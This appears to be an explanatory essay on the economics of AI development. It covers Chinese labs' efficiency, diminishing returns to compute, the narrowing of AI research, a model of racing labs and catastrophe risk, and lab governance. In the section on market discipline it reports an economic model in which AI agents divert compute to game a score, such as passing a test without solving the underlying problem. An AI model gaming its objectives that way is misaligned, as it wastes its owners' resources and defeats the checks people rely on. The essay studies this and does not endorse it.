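Customers also influence what kind of AI gets built. Baidu made its Ernie 4.0 chatbot free in April 2025 and ByteDance's Doubao has always been free, so no subscription covers the cost of each answer. Chinese companies also buy little software. Zhao calculates that software spending is about $84 a year per employed person, compared with $2,284 in the United States. Customers like these give a lab strong reasons to make its models cheap to run, but much less reason to save on training, because they don't see that cost.

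Under export controls, a lab that can't buy enough advanced chips must use them sparingly both to train and to run its models, however much money it has. Lee points out that Chinese companies couldn't have obtained as much computing power as American ones even if they had been willing to spend as much.

Alibaba and DeepSeek suggest that scarce chips and customers unwilling to pay much would have been enough to produce efficient models without pressure from investors. Alibaba's shares rose sharply in 2025, so it was hardly short of capital, yet Brookings names it as a pioneer of quantization. DeepSeek had no listed shares, so investor pressure doesn't easily explain its efficiency either.

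If scarce funding was a major reason Chinese labs were thrifty, they should have become less thrifty once funding increased. Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 110 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, up 185% on a year earlier. That July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which undercut its American rivals' prices by far less than DeepSeek's R1 had. This fits the funding explanation, but K3 was also much more capable than its predecessors, which might explain the smaller discount. One release isn't enough evidence to decide between the two.

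In the United States too, customers would have given labs a reason to build more capable models even if investors had been indifferent to size. Many Americans pay $20 a month for ChatGPT, and businesses have paid several times more for closed models than for open ones.

### Does extra compute still buy an advantage?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that the advantage from outspending rivals eventually shrinks. They measure a model by its loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token of a text, so lower is better. They use a standard formula:

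loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

Doubling the number of calculations used in training removes only about a tenth of the loss above 1.7, and no amount of compute can push the loss below that level.

They imagine two developers who both start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 calculations. One always spends $1,000, while the other's budget grows 3.57 times a year. Both benefit equally from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The formula gives these results:

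| Year | Growing developer's budget | Its loss | Loss of the developer who spends $1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 1.95 | 2.15 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.81 | 1.99 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.71 | 1.80 | 0.09 |

The growing developer's advantage over the other is largest after a little over three years. By year 10 the growing developer spends 336,000 times as much as the other, but its advantage is less than half what it was in year 3. With an older estimate of how models improve with compute, the advantage takes about ten years to peak.

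If cheap models will end up nearly as good as the best ones whatever the largest labs do, investors who reward ever larger budgets are paying for a lead that won't last. The evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had been catching up with the best ones on a widely used test. But when they compared models of a fixed size with the best, the gap seemed constant or even growing.

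The argument also covers only models that learn to predict a fixed body of text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether it holds for models trained by reinforcement learning or on AI-generated data. Such models can acquire skills that human text doesn't teach. Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 depend on reinforcement learning. A small difference in loss can also matter a great deal in a contest, just as a slightly better chess player wins most games.

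### Is AI research narrowing?

Computer science has become narrower, but the change started before the investment boom. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025. They picked the ten most distinctive words in each abstract and calculated a yearly Gini coefficient, which would be 0 if all the words appeared equally often and 1 if a single word made up all the appearances. The coefficient stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 over eight years. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to over 55% in the same period. Researchers moved between branches of computer science roughly 919,000 times, and 54% of those moves were into AI.

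The break came in 2017, the year Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and five years before ChatGPT. Investors who began to reward AI budgets in 2023 can't have started the rise, though they may have kept it going. Lu and colleagues attribute it to the success of each new method and to how universities and conferences hand out rewards, and they don't test the influence of investors. Part of the rise may also come from AI's growing share of computer science papers, which would make a few AI terms dominate the vocabulary even if AI research were as varied as before.

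*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reaches a similar result by measuring how much pairs of papers differ. Topics in computer science have steadily become more alike, while those in physics and mathematics have hardly changed. In health and life sciences, the convergence sped up after 2022. Spending on data centres probably doesn't explain that acceleration, so not every change since ChatGPT should be attributed to investors.

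Other research topics have lost share to language models without disappearing. At NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, language models went from almost nothing to the most common topic by 2025, according to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). Older subjects such as optimisation still produced many papers. If a conference grows from 2,000 papers to 6,000, a subject that grows from 200 papers to 300 falls from 10% to 5% of the total, even though more people are working on it. Whether that is narrowing depends on whether a subject needs a certain number of researchers or a certain share of them.

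The best evidence that companies narrow research comes from an older paper, *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020), which compared the topics of AI preprints with and without authors from private companies. Company research was less diverse but more influential. It concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and compute, and covered ethics and uses such as health care less. The paper also argues that no single company has much reason to keep a neglected method alive, because most of the benefit would go to others if the method later proved valuable. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that papers funded by the largest technology companies are more insular and more inclined to cite recent work.

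These studies show that company and university research differ, but not that shareholders cause the difference. One possible explanation is that companies hire people who already work on deep learning.

Money already spent on data centres could narrow research more directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that existing investments suit the current approach so well that any rival approach would struggle to use them efficiently. Suppose Harrow Cloud, the invented company from earlier, runs AI at a full cost of $100 per task, of which $70 is for servers it has already bought. A new method would do the same task for $50 but needs different chips. Starting from scratch, Harrow would choose the new method. But switching now would cost $50 per task and save only $30, so it keeps the old method until its servers wear out. Servers last about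 six years, so the delay is limited, unless Harrow keeps adding more of the same kind.

Llion Jones, one of the eight inventors of the transformer, blames investors more openly. In his October 2025 talk *How Competition Is Stifling AI Breakthroughs*, he said that record amounts of money and talent had "caused a narrowing of the research". He pointed to investors who will want a return, but also to academics who need to publish and a crowded field in which three or four groups are probably working on any standard idea. He also thinks transformers work so well that people have stopped looking for something better.

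Jones's testimony is useful, but he has a stake in the argument. He co-founded Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that attracts staff by promising freedom to explore, and he ended his talk by asking investors to back businesses of that kind. He also remembers the transformer as the product of lunchtime conversations, without pressure from managers, according to VentureBeat, yet Google was a large listed company at the time. This suggests that shareholders don't necessarily prevent open-ended research if managers protect it from them. Google's managers may have found that easier before they had such close rivals.

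### A race with shared danger

Labs rarely publish how much of their compute goes to safety research, so outsiders cannot check whether the share has fallen as budgets have grown. Economists have instead modelled labs' incentives. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each divide their compute between serving customers, safety research and making models more capable, with the safety share fixed at 5%. The model covers a "takeoff", the period from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

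A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps some value, and one also wins a commercial prize. A one-year head start over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize by 2.5.

Slowing down lets safety research catch up, so each month of delay makes a catastrophe less likely. Gan compares how much a month must reduce the danger before different decision-makers accept it:

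1. If one rule binds all three labs, a month's delay costs them only 0.25% of their value, because the profits arrive later. They accept it if it lowers the hazard (the accumulated risk of catastrophe) by at least 0.25 percentage points.
2. A lab that slows down alone also loses ground in the race, which costs it another 2.5%. Its total cost is 2.75%.
3. When only one of three labs slows down, the hazard falls by about a third as much as if all of them had. The lab therefore needs a month to be worth three times 2.75%, or about 8.3 percentage points, before it will wait.

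| Situation | Compute spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, prize is 25% of the industry's value | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Race, prize is 50% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race, prize is 75% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The second row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that labs spend half their compute on capability, and adjusted the contest until the model matched these figures. If the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. The size of the benefit therefore depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks AI is, though the rule still lowers the risk.

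Gan's model has no stock market, but investors help determine the size of the prize. If they valued every lab twice as highly, the prize would stay the same fraction of the industry's value and no lab would speed up. If they paid much more for the leader than for the others, that fraction would grow and all three labs would race harder. Recent funding looks more like the second case, since Anthropic's valuation kept rising while OpenAI struggled to raise money.

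The model also implies that an investor with equal stakes in all three labs would prefer the common rule, because it maximises their combined value. Funds that own shares in several AI developers are in roughly that position. An investor has less interest in slowing the race if it owns only the leader or doesn't believe in the danger.

In the model, a promise by one lab to slow down achieves little. If one slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals only reduce their capability research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three labs raised their safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to 54%, because safer development encourages them to race faster. Gan applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to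 safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit their speed.

Gan's model leaves out two effects of easy money that work in opposite directions. It takes the growth of computing capacity as given, which excludes the possibility that investors make the danger arrive sooner by paying for more chips. It also assumes that progress on safety depends only on the share of compute a lab spends on it, so a lab with ten times the budget and the same share learns no faster. If the amount matters too, large budgets make safety research more productive than the model allows.

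### Do markets discipline AI?

In the working paper *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, BIS economist Pinter (2026) asks whether ordinary market prices would keep badly behaved AI in check. In his model, companies hand their compute to AI agents. Each agent's objective combines the company's profit with a score that its owner doesn't value, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The agent can divert compute from useful work to improve that score.

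When agents divert more compute, companies produce less and want fewer workers, so wages fall. Lower wages counteract the diversion by making each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return to it.

The risk of an economy-wide disaster weakens that discipline. In the model, diverting compute raises the chance of such a disaster, which would destroy part of the economy's output. It would cut the profits from useful work but leave the agent's score untouched. As a disaster seems more likely, useful work becomes worth less to the agent, and it diverts more compute.

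The two forces can leave the same economy in very different states. In Pinter's worked example, agents may divert about 3% of compute or about 87%, depending on what they expect other agents to do. In the model, the probability of a disaster that destroys 99% of output is about 14% in the first state and 99% in the second. Pinter also asked leading AI models for realistic values for the model's parameters. Their central answers produced a single outcome with little diversion, but AI models' guesses about how AI agents misbehave are weak evidence.

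In Pinter's model, each owner takes the risk of disaster into account when buying AI capacity but ignores how much its own purchase adds to that risk. The market can therefore build too much, in which case a small cut agreed by everyone would leave people better off. In a version with two industries, however, one of them can invest too little, because expanding it makes the other industry's products scarcer and gives AI agents there more reason to do useful work.

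In Pinter's model, spending more on checking what agents do doesn't necessarily help either, because less diversion raises wages, which weakens the price discipline. But people would be better off if all companies together moved a little money from AI capacity to checking. This comes close to the critics' claim that markets favour compute over safety, but the model's investors aren't over-optimistic and nobody is trying to impress them. Like Gan, Pinter attributes the problem to a danger that companies share, which would remain even if share prices were always accurate.

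### Do investors price safety?

There is little evidence that investors demand compensation for AI risks. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) collected 7,787 articles about AI risks that The Wall Street Journal published from 2016 to 2025 and sorted their themes into seven types of risk. For each type, Shen measured how strongly a company's shares moved when there was unexpectedly more news about it, then checked whether the more sensitive shares earned higher returns. Higher returns would mean that investors were demanding compensation for that risk.

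The articles produced usable measures for only four of the seven types. The safety and failure of AI systems wasn't among them, so Shen couldn't test it. Of the four, only misinformation had a reliable effect. The shares most sensitive to it returned about 0.5% a month more than the least sensitive. But that measure peaked mostly on news about regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act and American executive orders, and Shen concludes that investors probably care about how clear AI policy is. Some peaks involved companies' voluntary safety commitments, so safety may affect share prices indirectly, when it leads to new rules.

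A stock market would struggle to price the worst dangers even if every investor believed in them. Suppose two labs are identical, except that one has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that ruins every company. Swapping that lab's shares for the other's wouldn't protect investors, because the disaster would destroy both labs. The two should therefore trade at the same price, so the market wouldn't reward the careful lab. Investors do have good reason to price failures that hurt only the company responsible, such as a lawsuit or a lost contract.

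Anthropic's listing is a recent example. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might discount the shares because the company has a legal duty to consider more than profit. No discount is visible, since buyers in the public offering paid about the same price per dollar of sales as private investors had. Neither the warning nor the duty stopped these buyers from investing, but we can't tell what they would have paid for the same company without them.

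### Safety and shareholders' interests

Most companies' directors are expected to put shareholders' interests first, but Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1* (2026) states that directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This legally protects directors who accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but it doesn't oblige them to put safety first. Under Delaware law, which governs the company, only shareholders can sue directors for getting the balance wrong.

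Control of Anthropic matters more than the wording. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore can't force a change of strategy.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, which he thinks serves good governance more than AI safety. Employees usually hold shares in the company, so the people who could overrule the trustees would have a lot of money at stake.

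OpenAI shows how a board with a mission can lose to people with money and skills. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days after staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. In October 2025 OpenAI completed its conversion to a public benefit corporation. Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School and Idan Reiter on companies that have given a guardian of their mission the power to override investors. Fried and Reiter count only three, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and the arrangement failed at the third, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Fried argues that OpenAI's conversion doesn't solve the underlying problem.

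Even a perfect guardian could protect a lab from its investors but not from its rivals. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic states in its filing that it won't slow development alone, and that it will lose to competitors if it doesn't reach the point where AI helps build better AI. A racing lab in Gan's model behaves the same way, and would do so even without outside shareholders.

Money already raised and promised also limits what a guardian can do. Anthropic can't cancel most of its compute contracts. If the Trust's directors decided the next model was too dangerous and stopped work on it for a year, Anthropic could still sell its existing models, but it would owe the same payments while its rivals took its customers. The directors would have the legal right to stop, but each new contract makes stopping more expensive.
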